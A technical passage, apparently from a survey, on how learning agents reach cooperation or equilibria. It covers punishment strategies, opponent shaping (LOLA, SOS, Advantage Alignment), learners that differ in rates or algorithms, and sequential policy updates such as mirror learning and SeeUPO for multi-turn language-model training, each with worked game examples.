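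In practice, agents usually see one another's actions but not their learning rules. Clifton and Riché study this case with experiments rather than a theorem. Their agent estimates how a cooperative learner would have behaved and compares this with the policy that best fits the other agent's recent actions. It punishes the other agent when the cooperative policy fits those actions clearly worse. Two such agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When one was paired with an ordinary learner, both ended up defecting.

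They also cooperated in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Against an ordinary learner, punishment worked but left the punishing agent with very low payoffs. Clifton and Riché report that the method needed a fair amount of tuning. An agent that took a different but equally good route to a coin could look like a defector, so they used entropy to keep policies from becoming too predictable.

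The principals must also agree on a welfare function and know both agents' rewards. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that a principal could misreport its agent's rewards to get a better share, and leave this problem open.

### Agents that allow for each other's learning

Punishment works by changing the other agent's incentives. An agent can pursue the same effect more directly by predicting how its own policy will change the other agent's next update. This approach is called opponent shaping, and Foerster and colleagues introduced it with LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

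Suppose each agent's policy has a single parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. An ordinary gradient learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as though θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = β · ∂V₂/∂θ₂ is the step it expects the other agent to take. For small steps this is approximately

V₁ + β · (∂V₂/∂θ₂) · (∂V₁/∂θ₂).

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁ while treating the last factor as fixed, which gives the update

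θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + β · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second term multiplies how much a change in agent 2's policy affects agent 1's value by how much θ₁ affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows how this can produce reciprocity. Suppose agent 1 always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability r after a cooperation, while agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long run their average payoffs are

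V₁ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq² and V₂ = 1 + 4rq − q − rq².

At r = q = 0.5, the ordinary gradient for r is −0.75, so an ordinary learner would reciprocate less. But agent 1 gains 3 per unit increase in q, and each unit increase in r strengthens agent 2's incentive to raise q by 3. The second term is therefore 9β, so a LOLA agent reciprocates more if β is above 1/12.

This effect requires memory. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, cooperating more often only increases the other agent's incentive to defect, since defecting gains more against a cooperator. The second term then pushes a LOLA agent further towards defection.

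In the repeated game with a memory of one round, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round over 50 runs with exact gradients, close to the −1 for constant cooperation. They mostly learned tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also paired different learning rules, with these average payoffs:

| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2 uses the ordinary gradient | Agent 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
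| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

This table is a small learning game in which each principal does better with LOLA, whatever the other chooses. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that expects its partner to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it averaged −1.17, which is worse than LOLA's −1.04. LOLA against LOLA is therefore a learning equilibrium among these three rules. The result is experimental, and they leave open whether an agent that searches more widely could exploit LOLA.

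LOLA in this form also needs access to the other agent's parameters. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents with this access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

### Making opponent shaping stable

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show that LOLA can prevent agents from settling on a good outcome. In their example, two agents facing opposite directions pedal a tandem with forces x and y. Each tries to minimise a loss:

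L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Ordinary gradient learners converge to x + y = 1, where their average loss is 0. Two LOLA agents each increase their own variable further because they predict that the other will decrease its own. With step sizes of 0.1, they converge to x + y = 4/3, where their average loss is 4/9.

Letcher and colleagues trace the problem to the shaping term, the part of the update that accounts for an agent's influence on its partner's next step. Removing this term gives an older method, which they call LookAhead. A LookAhead agent predicts its partner's next step but treats that step as fixed. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. It reduces p when shaping would pull the update against the LookAhead direction, and also when the agents' gradients become small.

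LookAhead and SOS provably converge to stable fixed points from nearby starting points if the step size is small enough. A fixed point is a joint policy at which every agent's gradient is zero. Its stability depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the gradients' rates of change. The convergence theorem also requires the Hessian to be invertible. Both methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction of escape. In the team game, the equilibrium in which both agents play action a with probability 1/3 is a strict saddle.

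None of this guarantees cooperation. The theorem applies to any number of agents and doesn't require a potential, but its guarantee is local and does not determine which stable fixed point the agents reach. LookAhead has the same local guarantee as SOS, yet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma LookAhead agents mostly defected, while SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. The evidence for cooperation comes from those 300 training runs. Clifton and Riché also note that the theorem does not show that the learning rules form a learning equilibrium.

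*COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent assumes its partner follows the ordinary gradient, so when two LOLA agents learn together, each has the wrong model of the other. Earlier researchers had suggested that this inconsistency might explain failures like the one in the tandem game.

Newer methods aim at larger environments, where computing second derivatives is difficult. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one called Advantage Alignment, due to Duque and colleagues (2025). An action's advantage is the amount by which it improves on an agent's expected return. With Aᵢ for agent i's advantage at the present step, the method replaces it for two agents by

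Aᵢ + βγ · Pᵢ · Aⱼ,

where Pᵢ is the discounted sum of agent i's past advantages, Aⱼ is the other agent's present advantage, and β here sets the strength of shaping. If recent play has gone well for agent i, the method reinforces actions that help the other agent, and if it has gone badly, actions that hurt it. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent i and 3 for agent j, and βγ is 0.5. With Pᵢ = 2, the new value is 2, so agent i learns to cooperate more. With Pᵢ = −2, it is −4, so agent i learns to cooperate less.

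Duque and colleagues proved that using this modified advantage in a policy gradient is equivalent to influencing other agents through their Q-values. This explains how the update relates to opponent shaping, but it does not prove that the agents converge to cooperation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests shaping with language models. In one experiment, the researchers changed the shaping agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, while its partner kept the original payoffs. In the only equilibrium of a single round, the shaper then cooperates and its partner defects. With shaping, all five runs reached mutual cooperation. Five runs is a small sample, and the shaper preferred mutual cooperation from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do if exploiting its partner gave it a higher payoff.

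## Agents that differ and learn at the same time

LOLA agents cooperate best when their partner also uses LOLA, and many convergence proofs likewise assume that the agents are alike in some respect. Agents outside a laboratory often aren't. Even people differ: Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, cite experiments on repeated games in which players varied considerably in how much weight they gave to recent observations. Each kind of difference breaks a different assumption:

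| Agents differ in | Assumption this can break | Example |
|---|---|---|
| rewards | one potential tracks every agent's incentives | one agent profits from a mismatch and the other loses |
| abilities | agents can share a policy or a table of values | one robot has wheels and the other has an arm |
| information | every agent sees the state | one robot cannot see its own position |
| algorithms | self-play | a Q-learner meets an agent that uses fictitious play |
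| learning rates | the agents' steps add up to gradient ascent on the potential | one agent learns four times as fast |
| timing | trials start and end together | one agent changes its policy in mid-trial |

Learners can sometimes still converge when an assumption of the convergence proof fails. For example, if gradient learners in a potential game have different learning rates, their combined step no longer points in the direction of steepest increase, but small steps still increase the potential. The learners still approach an equilibrium, though it may not be the one they would reach with equal rates.

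### Reacting at the same moment

Suppose that agent 1 plays a in the team game, agent 2 plays b, and in each later round both play their best reply to the other's last action. Both switch, so they mismatch again, and they keep swapping actions forever with a reward of 0. If they take turns switching instead, the first switch ends the mismatch, and they settle on b if agent 1 moves first or on a if agent 2 does.

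The cycle persists because these agents have the same reward, rule and timing. Random delays break the cycle. If agent 1 switches with probability x in each round and agent 2 with probability y, the mismatch ends as soon as exactly one of them switches. When x and y are both 1/2, this takes two rounds on average, and the two equilibria are equally likely. In general, the agents end up on b with probability x/(x + y). If x is 0.8 and y is 0.2, that is 80%, so they usually settle on the action the slower agent started with.

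### When one agent learns faster

The slower agent also has more influence when the agents change their policies gradually. Suppose they play a with probabilities p and q and follow their gradients, but agent 1 learns r times as fast:

dp/dt = r(3q − 1) and dq/dt = 3p − 1.

Measure both probabilities from the threshold of 1/3 by setting x = p − 1/3 and y = q − 1/3. The equations become dx/dt = 3ry and dy/dt = 3x. For a constant c, the combination x + cy changes at the rate

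3ry + 3cx = 3c · (x + (r/c)y).

This is a multiple of x + cy itself if r/c = c, so c = √r. The combination x + √r · y therefore grows exponentially away from zero, while x − √r · y shrinks. The sign of the first combination at the start decides the outcome, and the boundary between the two outcomes is

p + √r · q = (1 + √r)/3.

When the agents learn at equal rates, this is the earlier boundary p + q = 2/3. If agent 1 learns four times as fast, the boundary becomes p + 2q = 1.

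If the agents start at p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 and learn at equal rates, they reach the equilibrium worth 2, because p + q is 0.7, which exceeds 2/3. Agent 1 moves towards b at first and agent 2 towards a, but q reaches 1/3 while p is still 0.43, and agent 1 turns back towards a. If agent 1 learns four times as fast as agent 2, they reach the equilibrium worth 1, because p + 2q is 0.9, which is below 1. In this case p falls to 1/3 when q has reached only 0.23, and agent 2 turns back towards b. From this starting point, the outcome changes once agent 1 learns about 1.56 times as fast as agent 2.

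The share of starting points that lead to the worse equilibrium rises from 22% when the agents' learning rates are equal to 25% when their ratio is 4. It approaches a third as the ratio grows, because q alone then decides the outcome. Multiplying agent 1's rewards by four has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by four. Rescaling one agent's rewards can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach, even though it leaves that agent's incentives unchanged.

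### Slow policies and fast estimates

Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, give a rule for agents with different learning rates. An agent sees the state and its own rewards, and need not know that other agents exist. After each step, it makes two updates for the state it has just left:

1. It moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. The step size is α.
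2. It moves its policy a fraction β of the way towards the action with the highest estimate.

The agent then follows its policy, except that it takes a random action with a fixed probability θ. All three numbers may differ between agents.

The policy step size β must eventually become tiny compared with the estimate step size α, so that the other agents' policies barely change while an agent estimates its returns. With α = 1/n^0.5 and β = 1/n^0.9 after n visits, the estimates move about 6 times as fast as the policies after 100 visits and 40 times as fast after 10,000. Every agent's policy must eventually move more slowly than every agent's estimates. The ratio between two agents' step sizes must also stay between fixed positive limits, so a constant fourfold difference is allowed.

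The proof treats the slow policy updates as continuous motion. The potential rises whenever some agent could gain by changing its policy, so play approaches the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1, provided that some joint action makes the states mix. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. With exact estimates and no exploration, the outcome from p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 again depends on agent 1's speed. Agent 2 needs 0.18 units of time to reach the threshold of 1/3, while agent 1 needs 0.41 at equal speed and 0.10 at four times the speed.

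The theorem allows any fixed rate of exploration, which appears to be too general. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if both press a button, −10 if only agent 1 presses, 0 if only agent 2 presses and −1 if neither does. Agent 2 learns to press, because pressing is always better for it, but with θ = 0.3 it still fails to press 15% of the time. Agent 1 then expects −0.65 from pressing and −0.15 from not pressing, so it learns not to press. Once exploration stops, the learned policies earn 0. They are not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could earn 1 by pressing.

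### Games that almost have a potential

Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, include this effect of exploration in their analysis and extend the method to agents whose rewards have no common potential. They call Φ a near-potential function with closeness κ if

|[Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − [Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]| ≤ κ · ‖π′ᵢ − πᵢ‖

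for every agent, starting state and change of policy. The last factor is the ordinary distance between the two policies, seen as lists of probabilities. An exact potential has κ = 0. Every finite game has a near-potential function if κ is large enough, since even a constant function qualifies, so the concept helps only when κ is small.

Suppose that agent 1 in the team game also gains 0.1 for a match and loses 0.1 for a mismatch, while agent 2's bonus is the reverse. The gains around the loop of four cells now add up to 0.8, so the game has no potential, but the original team reward is still close to being one. If an agent shifts its probability of a by x, its bonus changes by at most 0.2x and its policy moves by √2 · x, so κ is about 0.14.

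Two theorems describe where the learners go. By the first, play approaches the set of joint policies where Φ is at least as high as its lowest value among the ε-equilibria, with

ε = Z(κ + λ) and Z = DN²√(2S)/η.

N is the number of agents, S is the number of states, and λ is an allowance for exploration. D measures how unevenly the agents can visit the states, and η, which is at most 1, depends on how well the states mix. In the modified team game, ε is at least 0.8 even with no exploration and no weight on later rewards. This is very loose for a game where both pure outcomes are still equilibria. Even in the original team game, with almost no exploration, the theorem guarantees a reward of only about 2/3, because that is what the agents get at the mixed equilibrium.

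The second theorem gives a sharper result. If the game has finitely many equilibria and κ + λ is small enough, play ends up within a bounded distance of one of them. In the team game, that could be any of the three equilibria. Both theorems also require that every state can follow every other in one step, whatever the agents do, and that all agents use the same step-size schedules. Neither therefore covers agents that differ in both their rewards and their learning rates.

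Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on four travellers who repeatedly choose between two roads. A road becomes unsafe with probability 0.8 if more than two travellers use it, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Each traveller's reward is the group's total plus the traveller's own benefit multiplied by a personal weight. With weights of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, the learned policies came very close to an equilibrium. With larger weights, up to 1,000, and with more exploration, travellers could gain more by deviating from the learned policies. The researchers take the near-equilibrium result as a sign that κ is very small in this game, but learners can also reach an equilibrium in a game without a good near-potential.

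### Trials that do not line up

The search methods that look for the best outcome need a shared clock. If one agent changes its policy in mid-trial, its partner's estimates combine rewards earned against both the old and new policies. Suppose agent 1 in the team game plays a for the first half of a trial and b for the second. Agent 2's average reward is 1 for playing a and 0.5 for playing b, so it chooses a, although agent 1 now plays b.

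An agent can reduce this problem by using a constant learning rate, which gradually discounts old samples. At a rate of 0.1, fifty new samples of an action reduce the weight of all older ones to 0.5%. If agent 1 keeps playing b for that long, agent 2's estimates become about 0.01 for a and 0.99 for b. The agents must therefore keep their policies fixed long enough for the old samples to lose their influence, and with random rewards the estimates still fluctuate.

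Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel removed the need for a shared clock in 2023, two years after their synchronised method for teams. According to Arslantas and colleagues, the newer method lets agents use exploration phases of different lengths. It applies to games that are weakly acyclic in deterministic policies, which means that from any joint policy, some series of improving changes by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. All three small games have this property, but the coin game, in which one agent is rewarded for a match and the other for a mismatch, does not.

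Weak acyclicity is a condition for reaching some equilibrium, which may again be the worse one. The earlier method for teams could favour the best joint policy because its agents compared their scores with an aspiration level.

### Mixing algorithms in zero-sum games

Convergence proofs for agents with different algorithms exist mainly for games where cooperation is impossible. Arslantas and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games in which each agent chooses its own method from a broad family that includes fictitious play and a form of independent Q-learning. An agent may observe its opponent's actions always, sometimes or never. It may know the game or learn from its own payoffs, and it may use best replies or smoothed ones that include some randomness.

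If the game has one state, any such mixture works. The agents' average play approaches an equilibrium, slightly distorted if they use smoothed replies, as long as the ratio of their step sizes approaches a positive number d. (Let d be at most 1, with the slower agent's rate on top.)

With several states, the theorem also requires the discount factor γ to be below d/2. Each agent estimates future rewards separately, so what one expects to win may not equal what the other expects to lose. This discrepancy, multiplied by γ, enters the estimates for the present state, and unequal learning rates can make it larger. γ must be below 0.5 if the agents learn at equal rates, and below 0.25 if one learns twice as fast as the other. If γ is the probability that play continues after each step, a game with γ = 0.25 lasts only 1.33 steps on average.

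Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, prove a less restrictive bound for a narrower case. Both agents know the game, see each other's actions, and use fictitious play with slowly changing value estimates. They are guaranteed to converge for γ up to the product of two ratios of the slower agent's speed to the faster agent's, one for updating beliefs about each other and one for updating value estimates. With equal speeds, every γ below 1 is allowed. If one agent is twice as fast in both respects, the limit is 1/4. The bound is a sufficient condition, so learners may well converge at higher values of γ.

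A designer can learn little about cooperation from either result. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give an agent the same payoff, so none is better than another. Arslantas and colleagues also bound the average payoffs in games that are nearly zero-sum, but the bound grows with the largest sum of the two agents' payoffs. In the team game this sum is 4, and at equal rates the bound allows an agent to average 8 more than its security level. Payoffs in that game never exceed 2, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible average payoff.

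### Updating one agent at a time

When agents share a reward, updating them one at a time can prevent their updates from cancelling each other. Zhong and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in heterogeneous-agent mirror learning, which allows agents to have different policies, actions and neural networks. According to *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the method guarantees that the joint return never falls from one round of updates to the next and that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

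The argument divides the advantage of a joint action among the agents. Let Qₘ be the expected return when agents 1 to m have chosen their actions and the rest still follow their current policies. Q₀ is then the value of the state, and Qₙ is the value of the complete joint action. Agent m's conditional advantage is Aₘ = Qₘ − Qₘ₋₁. Adding these up gives

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = Qₙ − Q₀,

because the terms in between cancel.

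The agents update their policies one at a time, each taking into account the new policies of the agents before it. Each agent maximises its expected conditional advantage minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. If it kept the old policy, both terms would be zero, so the best choice can't score below zero. The new joint policy therefore has an expected advantage of at least zero over the old one. If this is true in every state, the return cannot fall.

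The team game at p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 shows why the order of updates matters. To keep the numbers simple, let each agent switch completely to its best reply, without a penalty:

| Updates | Reward before | After the first update | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| agent 2, then agent 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| both at once | 0.6 | – | 0 |

When both agents update at once, agent 1 expects to gain 0.2 by choosing b and agent 2 expects to gain 0.4 by choosing a. The team loses 0.6 instead, because each agent calculated its gain against the other's old policy.

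Both sequential orders raise the reward at each step, but they end at different equilibria. Rewards have an upper limit, so the improvements eventually fade. With a random order, every agent has a chance to go first and respond to the others' current policies. If no agent can improve in that position, the joint policy is an equilibrium. When two agents both play b, neither can improve by going first, so the method leaves them there with a reward of 1.

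The method also requires the agents to have estimates of the joint advantage, and each agent must know how those updated before it have changed their policies. The agents must share a common reward, so the theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where their rewards are separate.

### When agreement is not enough

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization*, take another approach to teams whose members differ. Their method, HALO, trains a robot alongside simulated humanoids that stand in for people and learn as well. All share one reward but have their own policies. The method compares two directions of change: u, which combines the agents' separate updates, and v, the gradient of the team's return. It measures their disagreement as

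G = ½‖u − v‖².

HALO then uses the update closest to u that should reduce G at a set rate. If u already meets this condition, HALO leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, HALO subtracts just enough of the gradient of G from u to meet it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that G goes to zero if the functions are smooth and the learning rate decreases suitably. The proof also seems to need the gradient of G to be nonzero whenever the directions disagree, since otherwise no update can reduce G at the required rate.

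This guarantee concerns the directions of the updates and implies little about the reward, as the team game shows. With exact gradients, each agent's own direction is already its part of the team's gradient, so G is zero everywhere and HALO changes nothing. Agents that start with p + q below 2/3 still end up playing b. In practice, the directions differ because the agents learn from approximations, and reducing the disagreement may then help. The evidence for better teamwork is experimental. In simulations of nine collaborative scenarios, which included pushing objects and carrying them through narrow passages, HALO learned faster than the rival methods and levelled off after about 1.3 billion steps.

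### What neural networks change

The proof of steady improvement assumes that agents know their advantages exactly, can change one policy without affecting another, and find the best update. Neural networks satisfy none of these conditions exactly.

Hu and colleagues analyse the first problem for the algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models. One of these, PPO, limits how far each update can move a policy and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate values. They find that it keeps its convergence guarantee only if the critic is perfect. If the critic's error is at most e, the bias in an estimated advantage can be as large as

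e · (1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ),

where λ here is a setting that controls how far ahead the estimate looks. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the limit is about 1.8e. A critic that is off by 0.1 could therefore make an action with a true advantage of 0.1 look harmful.

GRPO, another common algorithm, avoids the critic by comparing each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts, but this introduces a different error. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time from the start of a task, but 90% of the time from a point it has reached partway through. GRPO still compares the result with 0.5, so every action from that point looks, on average, 0.4 better than it is. Hu and colleagues show that when updates are limited as in PPO, this bias in general removes the guarantee of steady improvement.

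Sharing a network creates a further difficulty because the convergence proofs for potential games rely on adjusting an agent's policy in each state separately. A network that has to treat two states alike resembles the agent that cannot see its position, whose gradient can be zero even when it could gain by changing its policy.

### A language model as a team of turns

Hu and colleagues propose SeeUPO for language models that work on a task over several turns, for example by calling an app, reading the result and calling another. They treat each turn as a separate agent, and all turns share the final reward. The agents are all one model at different turns, so carrying out the task involves no coordination between separate models.

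The method updates the last turn first and works backwards. Hu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, it converges to the best joint policy. This is stronger than mirror learning's general guarantee for teams, which is only convergence to an equilibrium. The stronger result is possible because agents that act later can see earlier actions. Suppose that agent 2 in the team game sees agent 1's action before choosing its own. It learns to answer a with a and b with b. Agent 1 then chooses a, because a yields a reward of 2 and b yields 1. Unlike agents that choose simultaneously, they don't get stuck at the worse equilibrium, because agent 2 will follow if agent 1 changes its action.

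In the practical version, the model makes eight attempts at each task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for that task, with some rescaling. After updating the last turn, the method multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the last response, and uses the result to update the turn before. For example, if the advantage is 0.5 and the last response is now 1.2 times as likely, the turn before uses 0.6. The method repeats this back to the first turn, so each update accounts for the changes already made to later turns.

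This version does not fully match the theorem. All turns share the same network, so updating the first turn can also change the behaviour of the last one, which the method has already updated. A limited update may not reach the best policy for a turn before the method moves on to the turn before it. In later turns, the model can learn to answer only what earlier turns produce, so if it hardly ever tries *a* in its first turn, it gets little practice in answering *a*.

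SeeUPO nonetheless performed well in experiments. Hu and colleagues trained two models with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, and BFCL v4, which tests whether they call functions correctly. Agents could take at most ten steps per attempt. Averaged over both collections of tasks, Qwen2.5-14B completed 15.2% of tasks before training. Training raised this to 42.8% with PPO, 40.9% with GRPO and 53.1% with SeeUPO. The newer Qwen3-14B reached 60.8% with SeeUPO and roughly 39% to 42% with the three other algorithms tested.

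SeeUPO also trained steadily in all four combinations of model and task collection, whereas GRPO and a related method, GSPO, collapsed in one of them. Updating in reverse order worked better than the alternatives. This fits the theory, but the tests cannot show that the model reached the best policy, because nobody knows how well that policy would do on these tasks.

The support is weaker for language models that learn as separate agents, because ALIGN's bound covers only average policies and the opponent-shaping result comes from five runs.

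### Agents that join, leave or ignore the rule

A designer may not control every agent for the whole of training. Some guarantees still hold when one agent ignores its prescribed rule, but they often protect only the other agents' payoffs:

| Guarantee | What the other agent may do | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret learning | anything | the learner's own average regret goes to zero |
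| Powers and Shoham | anything | the learner earns about its security level |
| Arslantas and colleagues, one state | play a fixed random strategy | the learner's average play approaches a best reply |
| Steering in one-shot games | anything | the remaining no-regret learners still comply, at a higher cost |
| Jothimurugan and colleagues | deviate alone from the plan | the deviator gains at most ε, with high probability |

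None of these amounts to cooperation by the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that finds its best reply to an agent that always cooperates learns to defect against it. In the stag hunt, if one agent always hunts hare, the mediator can keep the other hunting stag only by paying it more than 2 in every round, and the stag hunter still catches nothing.

Clifton and Riché's method also punishes an agent that departs from the plan, though the apparent gap in their proof leaves some deviations profitable. Marden and colleagues' rule and the one-bit method need every agent to take part. An agent that always signals 0 prevents the group from agreeing on a policy, and one that always signals 1 removes its own returns from the welfare calculation.

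An agent that merely stops learning does less harm. In a potential game, the others can treat its fixed policy as part of the environment, and the game among them still has a potential. Steady improvement also continues in mirror learning, because an agent that keeps its policy contributes an expected advantage of zero. But an agent that updates out of turn can lower the return, as the simultaneous updates in the team game did.

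Agents that join later are harder to cover because all these theorems assume a fixed set of agents. A new agent creates a new game, which may lack the structure the theorems require. For example, a team game is still a team game after a third robot with the same reward joins, but not after an agent with opposed interests does.

Even a newcomer with the right reward may have learned a different convention. Suppose many pairs of gradient learners train separately on the team game, from random starting points and at equal rates. About 78% of the pairs settle on a and 22% on b. Every pair converges to an equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but two agents from different pairs mismatch with probability 2 × 7/9 × 2/9, or about 35%, and earn nothing when they do.

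The agents could learn again, but a schedule that helped them converge now slows them down. With β = 1/n, an agent that has updated its policy n times needs another n updates to move halfway towards the best reply to a new partner.
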